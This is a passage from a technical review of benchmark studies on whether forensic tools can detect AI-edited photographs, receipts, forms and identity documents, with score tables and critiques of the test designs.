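| CAT-Net | 0.056 | 0.067 | 61.4% | 1.9% |

On ordinary replacements made with newer editors, TruFor's F1 was between 0.09 and 0.13 and CAT-Net's was 0.07 or 0.08. These scores are poor, and about the same as both tools' scores on the regenerated images in *TGIF2*. The false-alarm test is strict, because a single marked pixel counts as a false alarm and a claims handler would ignore a speck. But TruFor marked 1.8% of an untouched photograph on average, more than the whole area of many small edits.

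The tools did worse on the ordinary replacement than on the odd one in 26 of 27 comparisons (nine tools on three collections). The gap remained when Zhuang and colleagues compared only pairs with nearly equal changes in pixel values or nearly equal edited areas. They conclude that the tools partly respond to things that look wrong. Three human experts found that the editor had failed to draw the requested oddity in 128 of 500 pairs. In those pairs, six of the nine tools did slightly better on the ordinary version, which supports their conclusion. Someone forging evidence wants an ordinary-looking result, so the scores on ordinary replacements are the relevant ones.

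TextIn, a commercial detection service, did no better than TruFor on the same 500 pairs. Its IoU was 0.072 on ordinary replacements and 0.122 on odd ones, against 0.085 and 0.135 for TruFor.

A claims office might only need to know whether a photograph has been edited. *Seeing the Edit* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether released tools can tell 1,950 edited photographs from 1,950 genuine ones. Nearly all the genuine photographs were the originals of the edited ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, popularly called Nano Banana, made 13 kinds of edit, including removing an object and replacing text. The researchers shrank and recompressed both groups in nearly the same way so that tools couldn't tell them apart by file format or image size.

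| Tool | AUC | Recall | False positive rate | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIDA | 0.58 | 3.4% | 1.4% | 0.004 |
| PIM | 0.57 | 93.7% | 89.1% | 0.104 |
| HiFi-Net | 0.52 | 3.1% | 2.5% | 0.005 |
| TruFor | 0.47 | 14.9% | 17.6% | 0.046 |
| MVSS-Net | 0.43 | 64.2% | 71.9% | 0.011 |

PIM catches 94% of the edits only because it flags nearly everything. TruFor and MVSS-Net flagged genuine photographs more often than edited ones.

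The same researchers tested 4,893 edits by 18 other editors, including versions of GPT Image, Nano Banana Pro, Seedream and Grok Imagine. Over all editors, TruFor, MVSS-Net and PIM had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.52. TruFor flagged 6.3% of the edits and 5.5% of the originals. The photographs were small, about half of them only 416 pixels on the long side after processing, so the tools might do somewhat better on full-size phone photos.

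### LocateEdit-Bench and training on the editor

Tools that locate edits within an image score far higher when they have trained on edits made by the same AI models. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) made 231,000 edited images for *LocateEdit-Bench* with Qwen-Image-Edit, FLUX.1 Kontext, Step1X-Edit and BAGEL. Each edit adds an object, swaps one or changes an attribute such as its colour. A segmentation model then outlined the edited object to create a mask.

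Wu and colleagues retrained every tool on their own data before testing it on 6,000 edits from each editor. Their main test therefore doesn't measure whether existing methods are ineffective against editing by instruction, as they argue when introducing the collection. The table gives averages over the four editors.

| Tool | F1, all pixels pooled | F1, averaged per image | IoU | IoU after JPEG at quality 75 | IoU after blurring |
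|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SegFormer | 0.870 | 0.826 | 0.771 | 0.724 | 0.726 |
| Mesorch | 0.861 | 0.821 | 0.768 | 0.707 | 0.727 |
| PIM-Net | 0.820 | 0.794 | 0.729 | 0.676 | 0.630 |
| IML-ViT | 0.808 | 0.745 | 0.686 | 0.611 | 0.578 |
| ObjectFormer | 0.793 | 0.671 | 0.600 | 0.557 | 0.524 |
| PSCC-Net | 0.755 | 0.708 | 0.619 | 0.573 | 0.427 |

Three of these tools also appear in the test by Zhuang and colleagues, which shows roughly how much worse they do without retraining. On edits by Qwen-Image-Edit, IML-ViT has an IoU of 0.67 after retraining and 0.16 to 0.17 without it. ObjectFormer drops from 0.61 to between 0.16 and 0.21, and PSCC-Net from 0.62 to between 0.12 and 0.16. The two studies used different photographs and masks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap.

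Wu and colleagues also trained each tool on one editor and tested it on all four. They report that F1 fell substantially for every tool on editors it was not trained on, and that BAGEL's edits were the hardest. Much of what a tool learns in retraining is therefore specific to one editor.

The retrained scores may also overstate how well the detectors find edits. SegFormer, which scored highest, is a general segmentation model with no forensic component. Wu and colleagues take this to mean that finding edits requires an understanding of the scene. But every mask outlines a whole object, so the result could instead reflect object bias, as with the retrained TruFor in *TGIF2*. The test has no edits at random positions to rule this out, and no unedited photographs for measuring false alarms.

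It has no removals either, although removing a vehicle or a person is an obvious way to falsify a photograph. Removals seem especially hard to detect. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small vision-language model on Nano Banana edits, and it caught 70% of added objects but only 39% of removed ones.

### How the size of the edit matters

Detectors that give a whole image one score should perform worse as the edited area shrinks, and a simple model shows roughly how much. Suppose a detector averages its scores for all parts of an image, and wholly synthetic images score on average three standard deviations above genuine ones. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with the same spread, the AUC is Φ(3/√2), or 0.98, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If only a share s of the image is synthetic, the gap shrinks to 3s standard deviations and the AUC falls to Φ(3s/√2).

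| Share of image that is synthetic | 100% | 50% | 20% | 5% | 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.51 |

In *Detecting Localized Deepfakes*, Pandolfini, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) trained detectors on wholly synthetic images and tested them on 337,272 inpainted photographs. The best detectors' ability carried over only partly to inpainting, but they reliably detected edits to medium-sized and large areas, as well as pictures that a model had regenerated.

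In this test, however, the size of the edits varied with the model that made them. Edits by LaMa, BrushNet, PowerPaint and MAT covered 56% of the image on average, while those by Firefly and the FLUX.1 models covered 5.5%. Some of the apparent effect of size may therefore come from the newer models' edits being harder to detect.

The model also predicts that the size of an edit stops mattering when the editor redraws the whole image, because s is then 1 however small the visible change. The vision-language model that Nguyen and colleagues trained fits this prediction. It caught between 63% and 67% of edits that covered less than a tenth of the image, and 59% of those that covered more than a quarter. But for 65% of the edits it detected, the box it drew around the edited region covered the whole image, so it detected that the file had been processed without locating the change.

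Localisation scores depend on size differently. Zhuang and colleagues grouped their matched pairs by region size into small (under 5% of the image), medium (5% to 20%) and large (20% or more). The table gives IoU on ordinary replacements, averaged over the three collections.

| Tool | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| IML-ViT | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| FMAE | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| TruFor | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
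| CAT-Net | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.04 |
| ForgeryTalker | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.20 |

TruFor and CAT-Net appear to do best on small edits, but this may reflect how IoU is calculated more than how well the tools work. When a tool marks a smaller area than the forger changed, IoU can't exceed the marked area divided by the edited area. A tool that marks 2% of an image in which 30% has changed can't score above 0.07, even if every marked pixel is correct. ForgeryTalker appears to do better on large edits, probably because it tends to mark large areas.

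The retrained tools in *LocateEdit-Bench* probably did worse on small edits. All six tools in the table above have a lower F1 when it is averaged per image than when all pixels are pooled, and pooling gives large edits more weight. ObjectFormer's F1 is 0.79 with pooling and 0.67 when averaged per image.

Even the "small" edits in these studies are large compared with typical fraudulent edits. Only 4.3% of the test pairs from Zhuang and colleagues have edits that cover less than 5% of the image, and the average edit covers about a third. A single licence-plate character measuring 60 by 100 pixels in a 12-megapixel photograph covers 0.05%.

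### Where the test designs mislead

In all the studies, released detectors are close to useless on instruction-based edits made with current tools, at least once the photographs have been resized and saved again. These results depend on how the tests were designed, so detectors could do better or worse in a real case.

Redrawing the whole image makes a small edit look easier to detect than it is. Nguyen and colleagues showed this by making several versions of each of 630 edits and measuring how well the detector TruFor could tell each version from the original photograph. They resized and compressed all versions in the same way.

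| Version | Released TruFor, AUC | TruFor retrained on Nano Banana edits, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete output of the editor | 0.49 | 0.96 |
| Original photograph with only the edited patch pasted in | 0.50 | 0.72 |
| Editor's output with the edit undone | 0.52 | 0.82 |

The retrained tool detected a picture with no visible change (0.82) more easily than one that contained the entire change (0.72). It had mainly learned to recognize what Nano Banana does to a whole image. *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* (2026) makes the same argument about detectors of inpainted images. A forger who pastes only the edited patch back into the original removes most of that signal, so high scores on redrawn images do not reliably predict how well a detector will catch splices.

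In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the released TruFor had an AUC of 0.50 on pasted patches, whereas it had an F1 of 0.75 on spliced edits in *TGIF2*. The results probably differ because Nguyen and colleagues resized and recompressed every image, which destroys the traces TruFor needs. Their figure is a fair estimate for a photograph that has been sent through a messaging app, but too pessimistic for an original file from a phone.

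The corpus by McConvey and colleagues probably understates how well whole-image detection works, because it leaves out the newer detectors that did best on redrawn images in *TGIF2*, such as B-Free and PatchCraft. But it also understates what forgers can do, because most of its fakes are the first result of a fixed prompt, while a real forger can try again until the picture looks right.

None of these studies tests the case that should worry an insurer most, in which a current editing tool changes less than 1% of a full-size phone photograph and the change is pasted into the original file. Such a test would include untouched photographs from the same phones for comparison.

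## How well do detectors catch edits to receipts, forms and identity documents?

Wu and colleagues made all 4,061 forgeries in *AIForge-Doc* by using a current editing tool to change about 1% of a genuine document image, then putting only the changed part back into the original. Research on photographs lacks a test with edits of this kind. They set aside 812 forgeries for testing and compared them with the 812 untouched originals, so a detector can't score well just by recognising the sort of document that people forge.

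The images are smaller than most phone photographs, which often have 12 million pixels. The altered box has a median area of 5,589 pixels, which implies that a typical image has very roughly 600,000.

### Scores on spliced receipts and forms

The program that made the forgeries sent an image model only a crop around each number. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image doesn't accept a mask, so the program drew a thin green rectangle on the crop to mark the area to edit. The program also doubled the size of the crop before sending it, to keep small characters legible, and shrank the result before pasting it back. The researchers compared every forgery with its original and dropped those with blank or garbled text.

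The researchers tested two forensic tools without retraining them. TruFor compares noise across the image, and DocTamper, which Qu and colleagues built, detects tampered text. The researchers also asked GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model, whether a number in the image had been altered and how confident it was, from 0 to 100.

| Detector | AUC (95% interval) | IoU | F1 | Pixel-level AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
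| TruFor | 0.751 (0.726–0.776) | 0.358 | 0.434 | 0.916 |
| DocTamper | 0.563 (0.535–0.591) | 0.020 | 0.030 | 0.675 |
| GPT-4o | 0.509 (0.481–0.537) | – | – | – |

GPT-4o performed at about chance, and DocTamper did little better. TruFor did find real evidence of editing, with an F1 of 0.434. That is well below the 0.75 it reached on spliced photographs in *TGIF2*, but far above its 0.09 to 0.13 on photographs that current editors had redrawn. This fits the idea that a splice keeps a contrast between the patch and its surroundings. TruFor's map of suspect pixels was more useful than its single score for the whole image, and Wu and colleagues think that recalibrating the score could close much of the gap.

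TruFor's AUC was 0.778 on Gemini's forgeries and 0.521 on those by Ideogram v2 Edit, the other image model. Only 85 test images came from Ideogram, so the second figure could be anywhere between 0.45 and 0.60. The forgery program may also explain part of the difference. Wu and colleagues describe the doubling and shrinking only for Gemini, and TruFor's fingerprint network learned to detect patches with their own resizing history. A forger who skipped that step might be harder to catch. Wu and colleagues' public metadata also labels the Ideogram forgeries "qwen-inpaint", the name of a different family of models, so it is slightly uncertain which tool made them.

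### Forgeries by GPT-Image-2

Wu and colleagues followed this with a second version, described in *When the Forger Is the Judge* (2026). Its 3,066 forgeries, made with GPT-Image-2, alter fields including totals, dates and transaction IDs, according to ChannelNews' *AI Can Fake Receipts In Seconds But Can’t Detect Them, Researchers Warn*.

The next table compares the two versions. The last two columns estimate what an office would catch if it set its threshold to flag 5% of genuine documents. These estimates are rough because they assume that the scores of genuine and forged documents follow normal curves with the same spread.

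| Judge | AUC, first version | AUC, second version | Forgeries caught, first version | Forgeries caught, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruFor | 0.751 | 0.599 | 25% | 10% |
| DocTamper | 0.563 | 0.585 | 8% | 9% |
| AI model (GPT-4o, then GPT-Image-2) | 0.509 | 0.532 | 5% | 6% |
| People choosing between paired images | – | 0.501 | – | – |

TruFor catches 10% of the newer forgeries while wrongly flagging 5% of genuine documents. Flagging 5% of all documents at random would catch 5% of the forgeries.

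The drop from 0.751 to 0.599 suggests that GPT-Image-2 leaves fewer traces that TruFor can detect with its fingerprint. The mix of fields may also have changed, because phone numbers and addresses dominated the first version.

People asked to pick the forgery from a pair of images were right 50.1% of the time, about the same as guessing and directly comparable with an AUC. This is less surprising for a changed number than for a changed face, because a reader can see that an amount is legible and matches the font around it, but a well-drawn 8 doesn't show that the printer originally put a 3 there.

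GPT-Image-2 was hardly better at detecting its own forgeries. ChannelNews reports that it classified them as genuine nearly 85% of the time, and that more detailed instructions made it less accurate.

### Problems with the design

The first version of *AIForge-Doc* may understate how well detectors can do. Wu and colleagues left out CAT-Net, the tool that did best on spliced photographs in *TGIF2*, because it relies on JPEG compression and their files are in PNG, a lossless format. But they kept DocTamper, which also relies on JPEG coefficients, so its poor result may come partly from the file format. Converting a JPEG scan to PNG also doesn't erase the earlier rounding from the pixel values, so a suitably adapted tool might still have found the gaps that edits leave in it.

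Wu and colleagues also resized every image to fit within 1,024 by 1,024 pixels before running TruFor. The largest forms measure 4,961 by 7,016 pixels, so they shrank almost sevenfold, and a digit 60 pixels tall was reduced to about 9. Shrinking images this much was unnecessary, because TruFor can process images of up to 4,096 by 4,096 pixels. The harm is probably limited, since forms make up only a tenth of the collection and most of the receipts are small.

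Other choices make detection easier than in practice. The program pasted the box with a hard edge and no blending, and saved the result without further compression. When a claimant sends a receipt through a messaging app, the app compresses it again, and in *TGIF* one more JPEG save badly weakened TruFor.

The collection also contains fewer forged amounts than its name suggests. The 1,000 Indonesian receipts are the only group in which most edits change prices or totals. In the largest group, 1,696 English receipts, most edits change phone numbers and shop addresses, because the source data seldom marked where the prices were. Some edits are also implausible, such as a form on which "2019/2020" became "2319/2920". Pixel detectors don't use the meaning of a number, so implausible values hardly affect their scores. A model such as GPT-4o could have used them to spot forgeries, but it still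 scored at chance.

Several researchers who test document detectors have a commercial interest in the results. The corresponding author of *AIForge-Doc* works for Scam AI, which gains if free tools look inadequate. The company has released the files, with masks and a record of every changed value, so other researchers can check the scores.

Wu and colleagues compare TruFor's 0.751 with a score of 0.96 on a collection of conventionally edited photographs. The most serious weakness is that the two tests differ, as they acknowledge, in both the kind of image and the kind of edit. They propose running TruFor on documents with conventional edits to separate the two effects.

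### Conventional edits to documents

In *DocForge-Bench*, Zhao, Xia and colleagues (2026) made that comparison possible by running 14 published tools, without retraining them, on eight collections of altered text and documents. Seven of the tools were built for photographs and seven for documents. The study shares a corresponding author with *AIForge-Doc*, so it isn't an independent check. The table shows the best F1 that any tool reached on six of the collections at a threshold of 0.5.

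| Collection | What it contains | Median share of image altered | Best F1 | Best tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DocTamper | Automatic text edits in many document types | 0.71% | 0.914 | DocTamper model, trained on this collection |
| T-SROIE | Scanned receipts with altered text | 0.97% | 0.779 | ASCFormer |
| MixTamper | Copying, splicing, erasing and other edits | 0.45% | 0.695 | CAT-Net |
| FSTS-1.5k | Real-world text forgeries | 4.17% | 0.671 | CAFTB-Net |
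| FantasyID | Invented identity cards with face swaps and AI text | 2.88% | 0.296 | TruFor |
| ReceiptForgery | Phone photographs of receipts with altered prices | 0.27% | 0.260 | ASCFormer |

TruFor's F1 was near zero on DocTamper and ReceiptForgery, where people or programs made the edits with ordinary software, but 0.434 on the AI-made splices in *AIForge-Doc*. TruFor therefore struggles with documents even without generative editing, and its AUC of 0.751 can't be attributed to AI alone.

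The DocTamper model's F1 also fell, from 0.914 on its own test images to 0.045 on T-SROIE and 0.002 on ReceiptForgery. Zhao and colleagues think it learned marks specific to how its training forgeries were made. A model that fails on another team's conventional forgeries would probably fail on AI-made ones too, for much the same reason.

Training on documents gave no general advantage. CAFTB-Net, the best of the tools built for documents, averaged 0.34 across the collections, the same as TruFor and just above CAT-Net's 0.33. No tool reached 0.3 on as many as six of the eight collections, the modest standard Zhao and colleagues set for working reliably.

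The ReceiptForgery dataset is the closest match to an expense claim. Its forgeries are phone photos of printed receipts with prices or quantities replaced in GIMP or Paint. The test set has only 35 forged images, so scores are unstable, but a best F1 of 0.260 on edits made with such basic tools is discouraging.

### Choosing a threshold

Many of the tools were fairly good at ranking pixels by how likely they were to have been edited, but still marked the wrong ones as edited. TruFor's average pixel-level AUC, for example, was 0.83. FFDN, a document tool, had a pixel-level AUC of 0.904 on T-SROIE but an F1 of 0.043.

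Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the small size of the edits, because wrongly marked pixels easily outnumber those in a tiny altered area. They report that TruFor marks about 15% to 25% of the pixels in documents where less than 1% have changed, and that fewer than one in twenty of its marked pixels are correct. Developers tend to train photograph detectors on edits that cover 10% to 30% of the picture, which tunes them to much larger edits than those found in documents.

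One proposed remedy is to choose a new threshold using a few labelled documents. On FSTS-1.5k, the F1 score of PSCC-Net, a tool for photographs, was 0.104 at the standard threshold, 0.255 with a threshold chosen using ten images, and 0.319 with one chosen using 200. Its F1 on DocTamper rose from 0.024 to 0.110, and FFDN's F1 on T-SROIE rose from 0.043 to 0.102.

These gains don't fit the explanation very well. A tool that marks too much of the page needs a higher threshold, but the thresholds that helped were between 0.02 and 0.15, far below 0.5, so those tools had been marking too little. TruFor and PSCC-Net seem to have opposite faults, so one adjustment won't suit both. The share of the image altered doesn't predict the results either, since the tools did well on MixTamper, where 0.45% of the image was altered, and badly on FantasyID, where 2.88% was.

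Zhao and colleagues are too optimistic in concluding that new thresholds, not retraining, are the main missing step. They tried adjusting thresholds on 8 of 112 combinations of tool and collection, chosen mostly because they had the largest gap between AUC and F1. An F1 of 0.1 after the adjustment is still useless to a claims handler, and the new threshold made the results worse for CAFTB-Net on T-SROIE. The method also needs known forgeries of the right kind, which an office may not have.

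Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.05 can also add false marks to genuine documents, and it can't remove any. These tests don't measure that effect because their F1 scores cover only forged images. Zhao and colleagues have left for later the question of whether a tool can tell a forged document from a genuine one.

### Fully regenerated documents

*Beyond Natural Images* uses synthetic-image detectors on documents that a model has redrawn in full, which *AIForge-Doc* doesn't cover. Its researchers work at Nanjing University of Information Science and Technology, Baidu and other institutions, and state no link to Scam AI.

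Researchers measured how much harder documents are for detectors than photographs. They had the same models, with the same settings, redraw 545 camera pictures of documents and 545 of ordinary scenes. For each detector, they set separate thresholds for documents and scenes, each chosen to wrongly flag 5% of the genuine images.

| Detector | AUC, scenes | AUC, documents | Recall, scenes | Recall, documents |
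|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDA | 0.925 | 0.868 | 73% | 59% |
| B-Free | 0.881 | 0.842 | 65% | 51% |
| MIRROR | 0.818 | 0.781 | 56% | 49% |
| OmniAID | 0.748 | 0.620 | 38% | 29% |
| DRCT | 0.698 | 0.684 | 14% | 19% |
| Effort | 0.557 | 0.405 | 3% | 5% |

AUC fell by about 0.07 on average. A large part of that drop came from the detector Effort, which performed almost at chance on ordinary scenes. The best two detectors lost only 0.04 to 0.06, but their recall at a fixed false positive rate fell by 14 percentage points. DDA went from missing about a quarter of the redrawn images to missing two-fifths.

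One reason is that the traces of generation are uneven across a page, and many detectors examine only a square from the middle of the image. The researchers scored 25 overlapping squares from each redrawn image. On a scale from 0 to 1, the highest score exceeded the middle square's by an average of 0.24 for scenes and 0.33 for documents. The middle of a receipt may be blank paper, where a generative model has little detail to get wrong.

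Using the highest score from all 25 squares would raise the number of false alarms. If each square had an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, a genuine page would have a 72% chance of at least one. Real squares overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but an office would still have to set a new threshold.

Choosing the square with the most text works better. At the same 5% false positive rate, DDA's recall rose from 45% on areas without text to 63% on the densest text, and B-Free's rose from 43% to 59%. Of the five detectors, only OmniAID did not improve. The models seem to leave most of their traces at sharp edges, and letters have many of them.

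Text also lowers the scores of both genuine and redrawn areas, so detectors need a lower threshold where there is text. To keep its false positive rate at 5%, B-Free needed a threshold of 0.779 on areas without text and 0.214 on dense text. With a fixed threshold of 0.5, several detectors seemed to get worse as text became denser, although they were separating genuine from redrawn areas better. An insurer that tunes a detector on photographs of damaged cars would therefore need a different threshold for invoices.

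The researchers then built AIGDoc, a larger collection of 27,000 generated or edited document images from 13 models, and tested nine published detectors on it. The best, PROBE, was right 70.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers' own detector reached 69.5% when trained on ordinary photographs, 79.1% when it also chose the densest text, and 85.3% when it was also trained on 46,000 documents.

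Results varied greatly with the editor. The table gives accuracy on edits to fields such as amounts and dates.

| Editor | PROBE | Detector trained on photographs, with dense text | Detector trained on documents, with dense text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.5 | 99.2% | 99.2% | 99.5% |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 81.8% | 89.8% | 97.3% |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 50.7% | 58.9% | 93.5% |
| Nano Banana 2 | 50.4% | 57.4% | 60.6% |
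| Qwen-Image-Edit, on born-digital documents | 39.1% | 75.4% | 65.6% |
| Nano Banana 2, on born-digital documents | 36.1% | 50.1% | 50.0% |

Training the detector on documents helped most with edits made in FLUX.1 Kontext and hardly at all with those made in Nano Banana 2, Google's widely available editor. To make the training forgeries, the researchers passed genuine documents through the encoder and decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1, an open model. The detector probably learned marks that the decoders of many open models share, and Google's decoder may leave different ones.

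The last two rows cover document images that software created directly, without a camera. Accuracy below 50% on a balanced test means that a detector flagged genuine documents more often than edited ones. One detector, SICA, was right only 8.3% of the time on the Qwen-Image-Edit documents. These failures may occur because clean digital pages lack the sensor noise that the detectors associate with real images. A customer who submits a genuine screenshot of an online invoice could be more likely to be flagged than a forger.

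All the AIGDoc edits keep the model's complete output, as do the redrawn photographs that Nguyen and colleagues tested. The 85.3% is therefore weak evidence of how well detectors catch spliced forgeries like those in *AIForge-Doc*.

### Identity documents

Identity documents should be harder to forge, because their makers add features that ordinary printing can't copy. These include fine background patterns, laser-engraved portraits and microtext, which looks like a thin line to the naked eye. *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* (Vinogradov, 2026) tests whether image models can reproduce these features. Vinogradov asked models ranging from Stable Diffusion 2 to FLUX.2 and Nano Banana Pro to create identity cards, place a card in a realistic scene, replace a portrait and add lines of text.

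The results looked plausible at a glance but failed close inspection. Models smoothed away background patterns, turned microtext into unreadable marks and sometimes invented symbols. A portrait that should have looked laser-engraved looked like a grey digital photograph. One that should have looked inkjet-printed had grain that was too regular and lacked the tiny dots of ink. Vinogradov concludes that current models, used without special preparation, are a limited threat to checks that examine materials and texture.

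This is one specialist's judgement of a small set of examples. He gives no error rates and didn't run a blind test of whether inspectors could tell forgeries from genuine cards. Some of the damage he found was outside the area he wanted to change, even when he had masked that area. A forger can avoid that damage by pasting only the altered part back into the original. The model still has to draw any security pattern that crosses the new portrait, so his finding about those patterns also applies to spliced edits.

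Automatic detectors may not use the details that a specialist looks for. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* describes the 2025 DeepID Challenge, a competition to detect altered identity cards. The detectors TruFor and MMFusion were close to guessing on face swaps, with error rates of about 37% to 58% when misses and false alarms count equally. Face-swapping tools blur the border of the new face, which removes the sharp seam these detectors rely on.

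Every team scored near zero at locating small text edits, on a measure where zero is no better than chance. The forgers had used Poisson blending, which adjusts the colours of a pasted patch to match its surroundings at the border. The winning methods had improved on TruFor and MMFusion elsewhere, and the team that did best on real documents had adapted TruFor. The edits in *AIForge-Doc* are hard-edged boxes, so they don't test detectors against blending, which a forger could apply to an AI-generated number with almost no effort.

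The same survey tested publicly available AI models on wholly synthetic identity cards they had not seen before. At strict settings, the best model accepted more than a quarter of them as genuine. Detectors also did poorly on FantasyID, the collection of altered identity cards in *DocForge-Bench*, where the best F1 was 0.296. Zhao and colleagues say that all eight of their collections predate generative editing, but FantasyID contains text edits made by diffusion models.

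It is unclear how much criminals depend on image models to forge identity documents. OnlyFake, an underground site, sold fake passports and driving licences for about $15 each, and its operator pleaded guilty after selling more than 10,000. *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* calls these documents AI-generated. Vinogradov suspects that the site mostly filled in ready-made templates and used AI for smaller jobs such as portraits and signatures. If he is right, the quality of the template matters more than that of the model, and flaws in AI-drawn security features are less help in catching fakes.

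Detection also depends on the quality of the submitted picture. An identity card is 85.6 millimetres wide, so if it spans 3,000 pixels in a photograph, a microtext letter 0.2 millimetres tall is 7 pixels high. If an app shrinks the picture to 1,000 pixels across, the letter is about 2 pixels high, and no one can tell whether it was ever legible. Vinogradov warns that blur, compression and poor light hide the same details, and that a forger can degrade a picture deliberately. He suggests requiring high-resolution images and asking applicants for a short video of the card as they tilt it, because a real hologram changes with the angle.

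## Does retraining on new editing tools restore detection?

Retraining recovers much of the accuracy a detector loses when a new editor appears, as long as someone can collect that editor's output. In *TGIF2*, retraining raised TruFor's F1 on fully regenerated photographs from 0.14 to 0.75. Newer detectors have trained on more editors and far more images, and some score high enough to suggest that detection can keep up, but most of the highest scores are for editors that were in the training data or for images generated from scratch.

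### The best results so far

The evidence that retraining restores detection is strongest for wholly generated images. FOX, the detector in *Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection with Embedding-Space Explanations* (2026), had a mean AUC of 0.961 on images from 33 generators and 0.934 on the 14 released after December 2024, which include GPT-Image-2 and Nano Banana Pro. B-Free, retrained on the same data as FOX, scored 0.916 on the full set and 0.888 on the newer generators. These losses are small given how much image models changed in that period, although an average over 14 generators can hide one or two that FOX mostly misses.

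The largest training effort is *Venus-DeFakerOne* (2026), from a team at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company. DeFakerOne uses a vision-language model to decide whether an image is fake and a segmentation model to mark the altered region. The team trained it on 12.5 million images, covering documents, faces, everyday scenes and synthetic pictures, many of them from the company's private data. Its best-known result is 95.77% accuracy on GPT-Image-2, where it flagged 68 of 71 images. With so few images, the true rate could be anywhere from about 88% to 99%. All 71 were wholly generated, so a tool that called every image fake would have scored 100%.

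Small edits need a different approach. In a redrawn photograph, the unedited parts still follow the original picture while the edited part follows the prompt. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptForge-350k*, trained a network called ICL-Net to find that difference. For each edited point i in a training image, the network's loss includes

−log( average over edited points j of exp(s_ij/τ) ÷ sum over unedited points k of exp(s_ik/τ) )

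where s is the similarity between the network's internal descriptions of two points and τ is a constant. The loss falls when edited points resemble one another and differ from the unedited points in the same image. Without this term, ICL-Net's IoU dropped from 0.62 to 0.45.

*Detecting AI-Generated Forgeries via Iterative Manifold Deviation Amplification* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) presents IFA-Net, a detector designed to avoid learning about particular editing tools. IFA-Net rebuilds the suspect image using a model trained to fill in hidden patches of ordinary photographs, and treats the areas it rebuilds badly as unlike real photographs. These errors give a rough map of the edit, which guides a second reconstruction that exaggerates the errors in the suspect area.

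In principle, such a detector shouldn't need retraining for each new editor. But Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned IFA-Net separately on three of the four collections of AI edits behind the average F1 of 0.855 they report. The fourth, OpenSDI, is the closest to a test on new editors, because its training images came from Stable Diffusion 1.5 and its test images also came from newer models such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1. IFA-Net's F1 on OpenSDI was 0.620. It also did worse than an older tool, IML-ViT, on CASIA, a collection of conventional edits (0.587 against 0.806). A patch cut from another real photograph looks real to this method, and so will generated patches as image models improve.

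Several teams have retrained detectors for altered text. One test collection, OSTF, has 1,980 photographs of text in everyday scenes, such as signs, in which eight AI methods replaced words. The newest of the eight dates from 2023. Three more recent efforts use newer forgeries:

- TextShield-R1 is a vision-language model that Qu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *TextShield-R1*, trained on seven of the ten forgery methods in a collection that they built. The training rewarded it for naming the type of forgery, finding the altered text and reading it correctly.
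- DS-Net comes from Qu, Zhong and colleagues, in *Detect Any AI-Counterfeited Text Image*, a paper at CVPR 2026, a leading computer-vision conference. Its training shuffles patches of images so that the content makes no sense and the network has to rely on the generator's traces. The accompanying collection, DanceText, has 793,731 forgeries.
- The GenText-Forensics challenge at ACM Multimedia 2026 asked teams to detect forged documents, mark the altered region, name the type of attack and write a report. Koltsov, Vatolin and colleagues (2026), in *Team MSU GenText-Forensics Challenge 2026 Technical Report*, describe the entry that came third. A retrained version of the DocTamper detector marks suspect regions, one language model discards false marks, and another reads the document for contradictions.

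| Detector | Test images | Same generators in training? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICL-Net | Photographs with a local edit, fully regenerated | Yes | IoU 0.62 |
| IFA-Net | Photographs with an AI-edited region | Yes, for three of four collections | F1 0.855 |
| DeFakerOne | Wholly generated by GPT-Image-2 | Not stated | 68 of 71 flagged |
| DeFakerOne | OSTF, partly altered | Yes | F1 0.906 |
| DS-Net | OSTF, partly altered | Not stated | F1 0.782 |
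| TextShield-R1 | Genuine, partly altered and wholly generated text images | Yes | 88.1% accuracy |
| DS-Net | Genuine, partly altered and wholly generated text images | Yes | 93.2% accuracy |
| GenText-Forensics entry | Genuine and forged documents | Same collection as training | Detection F1 0.98, localisation 0.62 |

The accuracy figures are for sorting images into three classes, so guessing would score about 33%. The challenge result covers only 100 documents, which seem to have been easy to classify. When Koltsov and colleagues told an untrained language model to accept every region the pixel detector had marked, its verdicts were all correct. Still, the DocTamper detector was close to guessing on *AIForge-Doc* without retraining, so training on the right kind of forgery evidently matters a lot.

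### Scores on editors left out of training

Wang and colleagues also trained ICL-Net on three editors at a time and tested it on the fourth.

| Editor | IoU, editor in training | IoU, editor left out |
|---|---|---|
| Step1X-Edit | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| FLUX.1 Kontext | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| BAGEL | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| Nano Banana | 0.51 | 0.19 |
| Average | 0.62 | 0.41 |

Some of the training carries over among the three editors with downloadable models because they resemble one another, as the F1 losses between editors in *LocateEdit-Bench* also suggest. Very little carries over to Nano Banana, Google's closed model and the one an ordinary user is most likely to try. ICL-Net's average recall fell further than its precision, so it mostly missed the unfamiliar edits rather than marking the wrong places.

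DS-Net shows the same pattern on text. F1 here measures how well it found the altered words.

| DanceText test set | Accuracy, three classes | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Same generators and image types as in training | 93.2% | 0.836 |
| New image types | 94.0% | 0.861 |
| New generators | 80.8% | 0.687 |
| New generators and image types | 67.9% | 0.453 |
| New generators and languages | 63.5% | 0.394 |
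| Made by hand in commercial apps | 61.7% | 0.123 |

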